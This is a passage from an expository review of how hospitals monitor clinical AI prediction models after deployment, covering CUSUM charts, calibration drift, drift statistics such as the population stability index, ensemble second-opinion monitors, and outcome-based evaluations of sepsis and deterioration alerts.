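A CUSUM will eventually cross any limit, even if nothing has changed, because an unlucky run of patients is bound to occur. Analysts therefore set the limit by how often they can tolerate a false alarm, not by the 5% rule common in medical research. They use a simulation or an approximation to find the limit that gives that rate.

Steiner and colleagues set the limit at 4.5 for the surgical centre, which meant one false alarm in about 9,600 patients. The centre operated on roughly a thousand people a year, so it could expect a false alarm about every nine years. Steiner and Woodall accepted one in about 1,300 patients, which required a limit of 3.4 when the expected risk was 10%, 2.9 at 5%, and 1.7 at 1%. A hospital therefore can't copy a limit from a paper about a more common event.

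A hospital also can't copy a false alarm rate without considering how many patients it admits. A rate of one false alarm per 1,300 patients means about one a year in a small unit with 1,300 annual admissions, and about one a week in a hospital network with 70,000. If each alarm starts an investigation, the network needs a higher limit, which it can tolerate because it collects outcomes so much faster.

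R also matters. Steiner and Woodall simulated a rise in the death rate from 10% to 12.5%, starting at the 100th patient. A hundred patients later, only 12% of the charts tuned to a doubling of the odds were over the limit. Tuning the chart to the actual rise increased that to 15%. A change that small is hard to detect with any chart, and a hospital that wants to detect it needs many more patients.

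### Models that keep their ranking and lose their calibration

The CUSUM above tests calibration and does not directly measure how well the model ranks patients. Studies that follow models over many years suggest that calibration is the right thing to test first.

Guan and colleagues cite a nine-year study of acute kidney injury. As Van Calster and colleagues describe it, the researchers built models by several methods, from logistic regression to neural networks, on patients admitted to US Department of Veterans Affairs hospitals in 2003, and tested them on admissions up to 2012. The AUROC stayed at about 0.75, but as the share of patients who developed the injury fell from 7.7% to 6.2%, all the models increasingly overestimated the risk. Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2018) did the same for death within 30 days of admission, again with seven methods, in *Calibration Drift Among Regression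 and Machine Learning Models for Hospital Mortality*. The models still ranked patients well, but only the neural network stayed well calibrated.

The drift was larger in EuroSCORE, which predicts death in hospital after heart surgery. Van Calster and colleagues also summarise these data, which cover 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland.

| | Start of period (2001) | End of period (2011) |
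|---|---|---|
| Average predicted risk | 5.6% | 7.6% |
| Patients who died | 4.1% | 2.8% |
| Predicted divided by observed | 1.4 | 2.7 |

The AUROC varied between 0.79 and 0.85 with no downward trend. Surgeons may have become willing to operate on sicker patients because care had improved, which would explain why predicted risk rose while deaths fell.

All these models overestimated risk, which in a monitoring model with a fixed alert threshold means more false alarms. Overestimation can also keep a chart from detecting a real rise in deaths. If the true death rate had suddenly doubled at the end of the EuroSCORE period, it would have reached 5.6%, still below the 7.6% that the model predicted, and a CUSUM that looks for excess deaths would have stayed near zero. For this reason, Steiner and colleagues run a second chart, tuned to a halving of the odds, and advise re-estimating the risks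 when it signals. That chart is slower. With a predicted risk of 10% and odds that have really halved, it moves by only about 0.015 per patient, so it takes around 200 patients to reach a limit of 3.

Neither chart shows which predictions are wrong. A model could overestimate low risks and underestimate high ones, and the errors could cancel out. The usual check is a calibration curve. An analyst sorts patients by predicted risk, divides them into groups and compares each group's average prediction with the share who had the event. *Detection of Calibration Drift in Clinical Prediction Models to Inform Model Updating* (Davis, Greevy and colleagues, 2020) describes a system that hospitals can use to monitor this curve. The system updates the curve as new outcomes arrive and checks for growing error over a window of recent patients. The window's length adapts to how fast the data are changing.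 When the system detects drift, it also suggests which recent records to use to update the model. It detected drift accurately in simulations and case studies, but those tests don't show how well it would work on a ward where staff act on its warnings.

Calibration drift doesn't always do harm. *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models* (2024) reports on models for kidney injury, sepsis and delirium at several hospitals. The AUROC was stable over the years. Calibration shifted for sepsis and delirium, but this didn't affect the models' clinical usefulness, which the researchers judged by weighing correct alerts against false ones. This is plausible, because drift in predicted risks far below the alert threshold changes nobody's treatment. The result suggests that hospitals should care most about calibration near the threshold, and that a chart of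 overall calibration may sometimes flag errors that affect no decisions.

### What counts as one case

These charts are easy to apply to surgery because each operation happens once and the patient either survives it or does not. But a monitoring model may score the same patient every hour for ten days, and a chart that treats those 240 scores as 240 separate cases will be useless.

Suppose the model predicts deterioration within the next 24 hours and gives a patient a steady risk of 10%. If the patient then deteriorates, all 24 hourly scores from the preceding day count as followed by an event. Each score adds 0.598 to the chart, so a chart that starts at zero passes a limit of 3 on the sixth score. One patient's deterioration therefore sets off an alarm that should require evidence from about a hundred patients. The formula assumes that each outcome is new information, but these 24 scores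 share one outcome. They also share most of their inputs, because the model carries old values forward.

The same mistake makes accuracy figures look more certain than they are. Ten thousand scores from 100 patients contain little more information about rare events than one score per patient would. A hospital can avoid this by charting one score per stay, taken at a fixed time such as 24 hours after admission, or by using all the scores and estimating the uncertainty by repeatedly drawing patients, with all their scores, from past data. Taking each patient's highest score is fine for counting the patients who ever got an alert, but it will make a well-calibrated model seem to overestimate risk, because it selects the moment when the predicted risk was highest.

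The unit also changes the accuracy itself, as the eCART figures from Yale showed. Imagine 1,000 stays of 100 hours each, with 50 patients who deteriorate. The same model, with the same threshold, could produce all of these figures:

| Unit | Counts as correct if | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stay | the patient had an alert at any time before the event | 40 of 50 (80%) | 40 of 150 (27%) |
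| Alert | the event followed within 24 hours | 30 of 50 events (60%) | 60 of 300 (20%) |
| Hourly score | the event followed within 24 hours | 480 of 1,200 (40%) | 480 of 3,000 (16%) |

Counted by stay, the model raises no alert for 88% of the patients without an event. Counted by hour, it correctly scores 97% of the hours that no event followed, mostly because patients spend so many uneventful hours in hospital. A vendor could truthfully quote the 80% and the 97% side by side.

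All three units are valid. Counting alerts best measures the nurses' workload. Counting stays shows how many patients got any warning, although an alert four days before a cardiac arrest is not much use. Single scores are the most sensitive to how often the model runs. A model that recomputes with every new entry produces more scores for sicker patients, because nurses measure them more often, so a change in the measuring routine can change the accuracy figure even if the model stays the same. For a chart over time, choosing one unit at the start and keeping it matters most.

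### The Epic Sepsis Model in Michigan

The best-known check of a monitoring model against patients' outcomes was a single study rather than a running chart. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the Epic Sepsis Model at Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's hospital system. Hundreds of US hospitals were already using the model, with little independent evidence of how well it worked.

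The team reviewed 38,455 stays from December 2018 to October 2019. Sepsis developed in 2,552 of them (7%). Counting each stay once, the model's AUROC was 0.63, while Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At an alert threshold of 6, the model flagged 18% of all stays but missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis (a sensitivity of 33%). Its positive predictive value was 12%, so staff would have had to look at about eight flagged patients to find one with sepsis.

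In a later study from the same university, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (2024), Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues examined 77,582 stays from 2018 to 2020. When they counted all predictions made before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, the model's AUROC was 0.62, almost the same as in the first study. When they excluded predictions made after clinicians had begun to act, for example by ordering a blood culture or giving antibiotics, the AUROC fell to 0.47, slightly worse than chance. Much of the model's apparent skill seems to have come from clinicians' suspicions, which it picked up from their orders.

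Epic revised the model in 2022. According to the news site STAT, the company changed some of the inputs and the definition of when sepsis begins, and advised hospitals to tune the model to their own patients. Both Michigan studies used stays from before the revision, so their figures apply only to the first version. The wide range that Patel and colleagues found for the product within one hospital network is a reason for each hospital to measure the model's accuracy on its own patients, whichever version it uses.

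The Michigan result strongly supports comparing predictions with outcomes, but it also shows that charting can miss a model that ranks patients poorly from its first day, because its accuracy doesn't drift. If a hospital had started an AUROC chart when it installed the model and treated the first few months as normal, the line could have stayed flat at 0.63 for years. The chart needs an outside standard, such as the accuracy the vendor promised or the accuracy of a simpler score on the same patients.

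### How much of this hospitals do

In *Monitoring performance of clinical artificial intelligence in health care*, Andersen, Birk-Korch and colleagues (2024) searched the literature up to November 2023 for methods of monitoring AI in patient care. They screened more than 13,000 papers and other documents and found 39 that gave a specific measure or statistical method, none from before 2019. A third were opinion papers or narrative reviews, and another third were simulations. Only nine of the 39 described methods that someone had tested in clinical use or adopted.

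The measures were mostly the traditional ones:

| What the source proposed to measure | Sources (of 39) |
|---|---|
| Accuracy, mainly sensitivity, specificity and predictive values | 27 |
| Discrimination, always including AUROC | 11 |
| Calibration | 6 |
| Proxy or later outcomes | 4 |
| Fairness between groups of patients | 3 |

Few sources explained their choice, and Andersen and colleagues suspect it was based more on habit than evidence. Calibration appears surprisingly rarely, given the drift studies. Fairness appears even less often, and only one source reported using a fairness measure in practice.

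In Wigan, the positive predictive value of the model's red alerts fell while deterioration also became rarer. One of the less common proposals is to divide positive predictive value by the share of patients who have the event, which allows for the change in event rate. For the red alerts, this ratio fell from about 18 to about 14, so the lower event rate explains only part of the decline. The ratio for the older NEWS2 score fell similarly, from 4.8 to 3.9, as one would expect if the patients or the records had changed.

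Andersen and colleagues did not count it as monitoring when a clinician looks at a score and decides whether to use it, because nobody is then evaluating the model. By that definition, a hospital that relies on its staff to catch bad scores isn't monitoring its AI. That seems too strict, since the staff in Bern noticed a fault affecting every new arrival, but such observations rarely end up in a record that anyone can analyse.

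The review found one official guideline on specific methods. It gave little guidance on which measures or statistics to use, and it seemed to assume that hospitals can easily find out what happened to each patient.

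## The case for watching inputs and outputs without waiting for outcomes

Hospitals often struggle to find out what happened to each patient, and the answer tends to come late. If a model predicts death within 30 days, an analyst has to wait a month to check its predictions. For sepsis, somebody has to decide from the record whether the patient had it and when it began. The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) warns that judging models by outcomes such as mortality or readmission takes time, data work and expertise, and that most health systems lack the staff and money to do it thoroughly.

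Some predictions never get an outcome label. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) uses intensive care records in which the outcome is an abnormal test result, such as a high troponin, a sign of heart damage. The result exists only if a clinician ordered the test within 24 hours. Without it, no one can tell whether the prediction was right. The tested patients are also a poor guide to the untested ones, because clinicians order tests for people they are worried about.

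Inputs and scores are available for every patient as soon as the model runs. If a laboratory feed breaks overnight, an engineer can see within hours that the results have stopped, whereas an accuracy chart may need weeks of outcomes to show a problem. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems* (Naveed, Barnett and colleagues, 2025), a review of 136 works from many industries, describes changes in inputs and predictions as stand-ins for accuracy when true outcomes are missing. These stand-ins are imperfect because data can shift without making predictions worse.

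The cost argument may also be getting weaker. Rohren, Ahmadzade and colleagues tested a language model as an automatic monitor of a brain-bleed detector in *Post-deployment Monitoring of AI Performance in Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection by ChatGPT*, using 332,809 head scans from 37 US radiology practices. Labels could become cheap where a radiologist's written report already contains the answer, but not where the answer depends on a blood test that nobody ordered.

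### Counting faults and alerts

The simplest check is to count missing and impossible values. If 80% of ward patients normally have a new potassium result each day and only 3% have one today, the feed has probably failed. Engineers have to run this check on the data as they arrive, before the model fills the gaps with old values.

A range check catches a temperature of 98.6 in a field meant for degrees Celsius, but it misses wrong values that are still possible. If the ward's scales start sending weights in pounds, a 70 kg patient appears to weigh 154 kg, which is unusual but possible. The average weight on the ward would more than double, though, so it helps to check averages as well as ranges.

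The simplest measure of the outputs is the number of alerts per patient-day, where a patient-day is one patient in hospital for one day. A hospital with 300 patients and 30 alerts a day has 10 alerts per 100 patient-days. If the number of patients drops to 200 over a holiday and there are still 30 alerts a day, the rate rises to 15. The rate also changes quickly after a bad software update. If a hospital installed the new version of eCART but kept the old alert threshold, the rate would jump on the first day.

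Small changes in the alert rate are harder to interpret. A daily count that averages 30 will mostly fall between 19 and 41 by chance, and it varies more if some patients set off several alerts each. The rate also can't show whether the alerts concern the right patients. If an interface swapped the records of two similar wards, the hospital might get as many alerts as before, but many would be for the wrong beds.

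### The population stability index

The alert rate depends on a single threshold. The population stability index covers the whole range of scores. An analyst divides the scores into bands and compares each band's share of patients in a reference period with its share now:

PSI = Σ (q − p) · ln(q / p)

Here p is the band's old share and q its new share, and the sum runs over all the bands. Growth and shrinkage both add to the total, because the difference and the logarithm always have the same sign. Suppose that 70% of patients used to have low scores, 20% medium and 10% high, and that the shares are now 60%, 25% and 15%:

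| Score band | Old share | New share | Difference | ln(new / old) | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 70% | 60% | −0.10 | −0.154 | 0.015 |
| Medium | 20% | 25% | +0.05 | +0.223 | 0.011 |
| High | 10% | 15% | +0.05 | +0.405 | 0.020 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | | | 0.047 |

(The contributions add up to 0.047 before rounding.)

The usual warning level is 0.1, so this change would not trigger a warning, even though the top band has grown by half. If a score in that band triggers an alert, staff now get alerts for 150 of every 1,000 patients instead of 100. Even if the top band doubled to 20%, with the other two shrinking in proportion, the index would reach only about 0.08. A hospital that uses the index should therefore also track the share of patients above the alert threshold.

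The formula also leaves out the number of patients, so the index is 0.047 whether each period has 100 patients or 1,000. By a standard chi-square test, a difference at least as large as the one in the table would occur by chance about 31% of the time with 100 patients in each period, and about 1 time in 100,000 with 1,000.

### Comparing many variables at once

A two-sample test gives the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if both samples came from the same population. The chi-square test is a two-sample test for categories, such as sex or score band. For a measurement like heart rate, analysts often use the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. They find the share of patients at or below each heart rate in the old data and in the new, then take the largest gap between the two shares. With 1,000 patients in each sample, a gap of more than about 6 percentage points is significant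 at the usual 5% level. With 100,000 in each, the limit is 0.6 points, so a large hospital network would get warnings about differences too small to matter.

A second problem is that testing many variables produces false warnings. If analysts test each of eCARTv5's 97 inputs at the 5% level and nothing has changed, they should expect about five false warnings per round. They can demand stronger evidence for each input, for example by dividing the 5% threshold by 97, but then they are more likely to miss real changes.

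Testing inputs one by one also misses changes in how they combine. Suppose a mix-up pairs each patient's heart rate with a neighbour's blood pressure. Both lists contain the same values as before, so both tests pass, but the model no longer receives a fast heart rate and a low blood pressure together for the patient who has both. A test on all the variables together can detect this. The energy distance, one such measure, is twice the average distance between an old record and a new one, minus the average distance between two old records and the average distance between two new ones. If old and new records are alike, the result is close to zero. The more variables the comparison includes, the more patients it tends to need.

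Analysts can also train a classifier to tell old data from new. They label last year's records as old and this month's as new, train on some of the records and test on the rest. An AUROC near 0.5 means the classifier found no usable difference, while an AUROC of 0.8 means the data differ. Analysts can then start looking for the reason in the inputs the classifier relied on.

This method often picks up differences that don't matter. A renamed laboratory test or record numbers that rise over time can each produce a near-perfect result. More patients have flu in winter, which is a real change but an expected one. Analysts need to remove dates and record numbers, and to keep all of one patient's data in either training or testing, or the classifier may simply recognise the patient.

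### Estimating accuracy from the scores themselves

None of these comparisons measures accuracy, but if a model is well calibrated, an analyst can estimate its accuracy from its predictions without waiting for outcomes. Suppose the model flags 400 patients whose average predicted risk is 30%. About 120 of them should have the event, so the positive predictive value should be about 30%.

The estimate is weak because it assumes good calibration, which often deteriorates before other aspects of a model's performance. An analyst who relied on EuroSCORE's predictions in 2011 would have expected 2.7 times as many deaths as occurred, and could not have detected the error from the scores alone.

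A few outcome labels can correct much of this. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) describes a monitor that combines a small labelled sample with a large unlabelled one. In the simplest version of the idea, staff review the charts of 50 patients chosen at random from the 400 flagged. These 50 had an average predicted risk of 28%, but only 8 (16%) had the event. The model's predictions were 12 points too high, so the analyst lowers the estimate for all 400 from 30% to 18%. The paper's main experiments are on image classification and language-model answers, so a hospital can't use them to work out how many charts it would need to review.

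### Monitoring as a series of hypothesis tests

With most of these methods, someone has to decide how large a difference must be before the hospital acts. In *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health*, Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue that hospitals should use formal hypothesis tests with known error rates instead of customary cut-offs and occasional manual checks. They cite a review in which only 9% of AI health tools registered with the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had a plan for surveillance after release. Their position paper does not report a trial of the tests in a hospital.

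They divide monitoring into two stages. Each has a null hypothesis, an assumption that analysts keep unless the data give strong reason to reject it.

| Stage | Null hypothesis | In words |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Data shift | p₀ = p₁ | The data have the same distribution as before the model went into use |
| 2. Performance | M₀ − M₁ ≤ τ | The model's performance M has fallen by no more than a tolerance τ, which the hospital chooses |

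If the first stage finds a significant change, analysts move on to the second. If performance has fallen too far, they look for the patient groups most affected and collect labels from them to recalibrate the model.

Only part of this proposal works without outcomes. Analysts can compare old and new inputs immediately, but they need labels for the second stage. They also need labels in the first stage to find out whether the event has become more common or whether its relation to the inputs has changed. If a new treatment lowered patients' risk without altering the measurements that the model uses, a test of the inputs alone would not detect the change, and the hospital would never reach the second stage. The proposal is therefore better as a way to use fewer labels than as a way to do without them, and Dolin and colleagues list the shortage of labels as an open problem.

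The main attraction is error control. A test at the 5% level raises a false alarm in 5% of the cases where nothing has changed, and analysts can work out how many patients they need to detect a change of a given size. Many popular measures of difference have no such guarantee, and Dolin and colleagues call them heuristics. They don't mention the stability index, but it has the same problem because it is the sum, in both directions, of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is on their list.

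They show how to turn any such measure into a proper test by shuffling the data:

1. Compute the measure for the old and new patients.
2. Put all the patients together and split them at random into two groups of the original sizes.
3. Compute the measure again for these random groups, and repeat about 1,000 times.
4. If fewer than 5% of the random splits give a value as large as the real one, reject the null hypothesis.

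For the stability index of 0.047, this would give a warning with 1,000 patients in each period but usually not with 100. The analyst has to shuffle whole patients rather than single scores.

A test that finds no problem is weak evidence of safety. Dolin and colleagues call the second stage useful for "demonstrating sustained performance", but their test takes sustained performance as the null hypothesis, and a test on a small enough sample will almost never reject it. Suppose a hospital requires a sensitivity of at least 70%, and the true sensitivity has fallen to 60%. A test at the 5% significance level on 20 patients with sepsis would detect the shortfall only about one time in four. To demonstrate sustained performance, the hospital would have to take as its null hypothesis that performance has fallen too far, and collect enough outcomes to reject it.

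Monitoring consists of repeated testing, but the paper has surprisingly little on it. A hospital that runs one test a week at the 5% level should expect two or three false alarms a year even if nothing changes, and it has a 93% chance of at least one if the weeks are independent. In one sentence of their literature review, Dolin and colleagues mention procedures that control false alarms across many tests over time, but they don't build these into their own framework, and they leave time-dependent data to future work. They also class control charts as heuristics, although their designers set the charts' limits by how often a false alarm will occur in continuous use, which is closer to what a hospital needs.

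Some of their objections to rival methods also apply to their own. They fault conformal prediction, which gives a range of plausible answers with each prediction, for assuming, in effect, that the order of patients doesn't matter. Seasons, sites and treatments make that unrealistic in a hospital. But their own tests make a stronger assumption, that patients within each period are independent and come from one unchanging population.

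*CheXstray* (Soin, Merkow and colleagues, 2022) describes an early monitoring system for medical images. The system compares the latest 30 days of chest X-rays with a reference set, using the details stored with each image (such as the patient's age and the machine's maker), a compressed description of the image, and the scores of the model being monitored. It combines the differences into one number. Soin and colleagues found p-values noisy and inconsistent, so they ignored them and tracked the size of the differences. Their approach differs from that of Dolin and colleagues, but analysts can combine the two by tracking the size of a difference and using shuffling to judge whether it is due to chance.

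In simulations, CheXstray's number changed along with the model's AUROC. But one of the tests was rather favourable to CheXstray, because the team lowered accuracy by filling the data with X-rays that the model had scored badly, which by itself changes the pattern of scores that CheXstray measures. They had also used similarly selected X-rays to help choose how much weight to give each measure. A real fault might change CheXstray's number less.

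### Second opinions from other models

A change in a distribution shows that something is different about a group of patients, but a clinician can't tell from it whether to trust the prediction for one of them. Researchers at Stanford University developed the Ensemble Monitoring Model (EMM) to help clinicians make that judgment for brain scans. *Automated Real-time Assessment of Intracranial Hemorrhage Detection AI* (Fang, Johnston and colleagues, 2025) reports the experiments, and *Operationalizing Real-Time Monitoring of Clinical AI* (Fang, Cheuy and colleagues, 2026) makes the policy case.

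EMM consists of five image models with different designs, all trained to detect bleeding inside the skull. Each classifies the same scan independently of the deployed detector. EMM uses the share of the five whose answers match the detector's as a measure of confidence in the detector's answer. The hospital needs only the detector's yes or no, so it can use the method with commercial products whose makers keep the details secret.

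The team tried it on 2,919 head scans, 1,315 of them with bleeding, and a commercial detector that the FDA had cleared.

| | Detector right | Detector wrong | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five agreed with the detector | 1,479 | 138 | 91% |
| At least one disagreed | 848 | 454 | 65% |
| All scans | 2,327 | 592 | 80% |

Agreement is informative, but all five models agreed with the detector in 138 of its 592 errors (23%). These were mostly very faint bleeds or features that look like blood, such as calcium deposits. The paper's subtotals match the 1,315 scans with bleeding only if "positive" and "negative" refer to the detector's answer. On that reading, 117 of the 138 errors were missed bleeds, and a radiologist would have seen all five models wrongly agree with the detector that there was no bleeding.

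The team also estimated whether warnings would be worth the extra work. EMM flagged a positive answer if two or fewer of the five models agreed with it, and a negative answer only if none did. The gains below are relative to the detector's accuracy, and a false alarm is an unnecessary review of a correct answer.

| Share of scans with bleeding | Positive answers: gain | Positive answers: false alarms | Negative answers: gain | Negative answers: false alarms |
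|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 4.7% | 0.89% | 3.4% | 1.1% |
| 15% | 11% | 0.45% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| 5% | 38% | 0.14% | 0.41% | 1.4% |

Warnings about positive answers look worthwhile in every row. For negative answers, the false alarms roughly equal the gain at 15% and exceed it at 5%. All the gains are calculated as if a radiologist's second look were always right. The team did not test that, so the real gains would probably be smaller.

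EMM needs no labels while it is running, but training the five models took 18,370 labelled scans. According to Fang and colleagues, adding more scans stops helping much at about 10,000. The policy brief gives a lower figure of roughly a quarter of the set, or about 4,600. Either is a lot for a hospital to label for each new use. The brief also reports that performance differed by gender, age and race. The researchers suggest tracking the level of agreement over weeks or months to detect drift, but they have not tested this.

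A bedside version would need several changes. All five models would read the same patient record, so if the potassium feed failed, they could all use the same old result and agree on a wrong score. At least one should therefore work from different data, such as vital signs alone. The developers would also have to define agreement for scores that change throughout the day and run on different scales. They could compare how each model ranks a patient among everyone on the ward, and require a disagreement to last for some time before it triggers a warning.

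Checking a warning would be harder too. A radiologist can often settle whether a scan shows blood by looking at it again. A nurse who examines a patient flagged for future deterioration can assess the patient's current condition but can't yet tell whether the prediction is right.

The biggest obstacle is probably that deterioration is rare, so a hospital ward belongs in the bottom row of the table. Nobody has shown that the brain-scan results apply to bedside monitoring. If they did, a bedside EMM would be good at identifying doubtful alerts but poor at finding sick patients with reassuring scores, who are in more danger.

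A hospital that runs NEWS2 alongside its monitoring model, as the one in Wigan did, already has a simple score to compare with the model's output. But hospitals buy these models partly to find patients NEWS2 misses, so a disagreement may mean the model is working as intended.

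## The case for judging the model by what happens to patients

Comparing a monitoring model with NEWS2, with past data or with outcome labels tests whether its scores are right. Hospitals install these models so that fewer patients die or collapse on a ward, and correct scores don't guarantee that. If a score rises to a dangerous level at 2 a.m., the patient gains nothing from it if nobody looks at the screen until 7 a.m. or if the nurse had already called a doctor at 1 a.m.

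A mediocre score can still help patients. At Yale, the Epic Deterioration Index ranked patients less well than NEWS. But if its alerts bring a critical care nurse to patients who would otherwise have waited until morning, they may save some lives. A hospital that judged only by AUROC would choose the score that ranks patients better, even if only the other score came with a response team.

A model can also cause harm that accuracy figures don't measure. A response team busy with false alarms reaches other patients late, and a doctor may wait because a patient's score is low. Supporters of this view therefore treat the model, the alert and the staff who respond as one treatment, and ask whether patients who get it do better. Yin, Li and colleagues (2026) take this position in *Clinical Surveillance Technologies in Nonintensive Care Unit Hospital Settings* after reviewing 28 randomised trials.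 They point out that an accurate model may change nothing if no one is assigned to respond, or if the warning comes after clinicians have already recognised the problem.

Patients' results also stay meaningful once staff act on alerts, because a prevented death counts in the model's favour.

### From the alert to the patient

The drawback is that deaths are a slow measure. Suppose 1% of a hospital's patients die and a model lowers that to 0.8%. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% level, analysts need about 35,000 patients with the model and 35,000 without. Most hospitals would wait years. In the meantime they can track the steps between the alert and the outcome, as in these invented figures:

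| Step | January | June |
|---|---|---|
| Alerts sent | 300 | 300 |
| Staff acknowledged the alert within an hour | 240 | 150 |
| Someone then assessed the patient | 200 | 125 |
| The assessment led to a change in treatment | 80 | 50 |
| Deaths among patients with an alert | 24 | 27 |

The rise in deaths could easily be chance, but the fall in acknowledgements from 80% to 50% is unlikely to be. Staff still assess about five in six of the patients whose alerts they acknowledge, and change treatment for 40% of those they assess, so the hospital knows to investigate why staff are acknowledging fewer alerts.

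The alert process can fail before anyone has a chance to respond. If alerts go to a phone that nobody carries any more, the model keeps producing high scores but no one receives them. An engineer can find this fault by comparing the number of scores above the threshold with the number of messages delivered.

At the next step, the warning sign is a rising share of alerts that staff ignore or dismiss. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* reports that TREWS, the Johns Hopkins sepsis system, sent 31,591 alerts in five hospitals over two years. Staff entered an evaluation for 89% of them, 53% within an hour and 73% within three hours. At another health system, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*, staff acknowledged only 13% of the Epic Sepsis Model's alerts in 2023. Acknowledgement may mean different things in the two systems, so a hospital learns more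 from its own trend than from comparing these figures.

Staff confirmed sepsis in only 38% of the TREWS alerts they evaluated, so they were presumably right to dismiss many of the others. A rising dismissal rate may mean that the alerts have got worse, or that the ward is short of nurses. Clinicians can find out by reviewing a random sample of dismissed alerts. The model or its threshold needs attention if most of those patients were well, and the way staff respond to alerts needs attention if many were sick.

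Staff can also acknowledge an alert with one click and never visit the patient. If this becomes more common, the number of acknowledgements stays high while staff take fewer vital signs, order fewer blood tests and call the response team less often in the hour after an alert.

Treatment may be late even when a doctor acts at once, such as when the pharmacy takes three hours to send an antibiotic. Timing the order and the first dose separately shows which part is slow. *Advances in Data-Driven Early Warning Systems for Sepsis* reports that in a Thai trial, 68% of emergency patients with sepsis in the alert group got antibiotics within an hour, against about 60% in the comparison group. These figures don't show whether the faster care helped more patients survive.

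If treatment speeds up but deaths don't fall, the alerts may mostly be for patients whom staff would have treated in time anyway. Hospitals should also count the harms of faster treatment, such as antibiotics given to people without an infection, because a hospital could improve its antibiotic times by treating everyone.

### Before and after

The easiest way to judge a model by results is to compare patient outcomes before and after its introduction. St. Luke's, a health network in Pennsylvania and New Jersey, did this with the Epic index. A score above 60 alerts a remote centre, where a nurse watches all patients on three screens. The Philadelphia Inquirer's *St. Luke’s Health Network uses AI tool to reduce cardiac arrests* reports that, by the network's own figures, cardiac arrests fell by 34% and rapid-response transfers to intensive care by 12% from 2022 to 2024. Survival after an arrest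 rose from 24% to 36%.

These figures can't show how much of the change came from the model. Other events at the same time can strongly distort a before-and-after comparison, as Bonnici, Gerry and colleagues (2016) warn in *Evaluation of the effects of implementing an electronic early warning score system*. For instance, the mix of patients changed as the pandemic receded. The remote centre may also have helped, whatever score it used. And if 2022 was an unusually bad year, some improvement was likely anyway.

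The whole fall in cardiac arrests was in fatal ones. For every 100 arrests in 2022, 24 patients survived and 76 died. After the 34% fall, there were 66 arrests, and with 36% survival, 24 patients survived and 42 died. The model may have helped staff prevent the deadliest arrests. But the same pattern would appear if more dying patients had do-not-resuscitate orders, because hospitals generally don't count a death without a resuscitation attempt as a cardiac arrest.

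A larger study of the same index offers more evidence that staff acted on the alerts. Perry (2026), in *RWJBarnabas AI study links early warnings to lower mortality*, describes results from 11 New Jersey hospitals and 23,132 high-risk patients. After the hospitals introduced the index, the share of stays with a rapid-response call rose from 25.3% to 37.5%, and mortality fell from 23.1% to 18.6%. The alerts went straight to the response teams, so calls would be expected to rise if staff acted on them. However, the researchers credit the whole programme, which included staff training. If "high-risk" means a high score, measuring patients more often could also lower the group's death rate without saving anyone, because nurses would catch more brief spikes in the score and so add less sick patients to the group.

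A comparison group without the alerts removes some of these doubts. *Machine Learning in Causal Effect Estimation and Causal Evaluation of ML‐Enabled Interventions* describes a Canadian study of CHARTwatch, a deterioration alert. The study compared 13,649 general medicine admissions with 8,470 on specialist wards that did not use the alert. If the death rate fell by 3 percentage points on the wards with alerts and by 2 on the others, analysts would attribute only 1 point to the alerts. This assumes that, without the alerts, the death rate would have changed by the same amount in both groups.

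### Fast and slow responders

The main TREWS study, *Prospective, Multi-site Study of Patient Outcomes* (Adams, Henry and colleagues, 2022), compared patients within the same period. It covered 6,877 patients with sepsis whom the system had flagged before they got antibiotics. After adjustment for how sick the patients were, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower among those whose alert a clinician confirmed within three hours than among the others.

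All these patients had an alert, so the study can't show what would have happened without TREWS. Clinicians also don't answer alerts at random. They may quickly confirm sepsis in a patient with a fever and low blood pressure but take longer when the illness is confusing, and patients with confusing illnesses may do worse anyway. A well-staffed ward may both answer faster and give better care. Statistical adjustment can account only for recorded differences.

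Comparing patients whose doctors acted on an alert with patients whose doctors did not can be badly misleading. In *DeepCARS-Identified High-Risk Patients*, Jang, Yoo and colleagues (2025) followed 830 patients at a Korean hospital who had an alert from a cardiac arrest model. Doctors intervened for 489 and only observed the other 341. The death rates were 38.2% with intervention and 1.8% without in the paper's results, but 34.8% and 9.7% in its abstract. In both versions, the patients who received an intervention died far more often, because doctors had picked out the sickest and because "interventions" included decisions to forgo life support. The difference is therefore not evidence that responding to alerts kills patients.

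*Clinical Effectiveness of an Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction Model for Cardiac Arrest* found the opposite with a similar comparison. Of 2,906 patients with an alert, 1.06% of those whom staff reassessed or treated within 24 hours (about 15 patients) had a cardiac arrest on the ward, against 2.07% of the rest (about 31). Part of the gap may come from how the study formed its groups. A patient who had a cardiac arrest an hour after the alert, before anyone had responded, would count as having had no response. And a patient moved to intensive care could no longer have an arrest on the ward.

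The TREWS result is often overstated. Nobody assigned patients to faster or slower responses in the study, but *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* calls it a trial that showed fewer deaths. None of the 28 randomised trials that Yin and colleagues reviewed tested TREWS.

### Randomising the wards

In a stepped introduction, wards start using the model one after another in random order. Each ward provides data from before and after it starts, and the wards still waiting show what happens over the same period without the model. Managers often like this design because every ward eventually gets the model, but no comparison group remains after the last step. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Clinical Effectiveness of AI-Based Cardiac Arrest Prediction System for General Ward Patients*, plan such a trial in several Korean hospitals. Their listed affiliations include the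 company VUNO.

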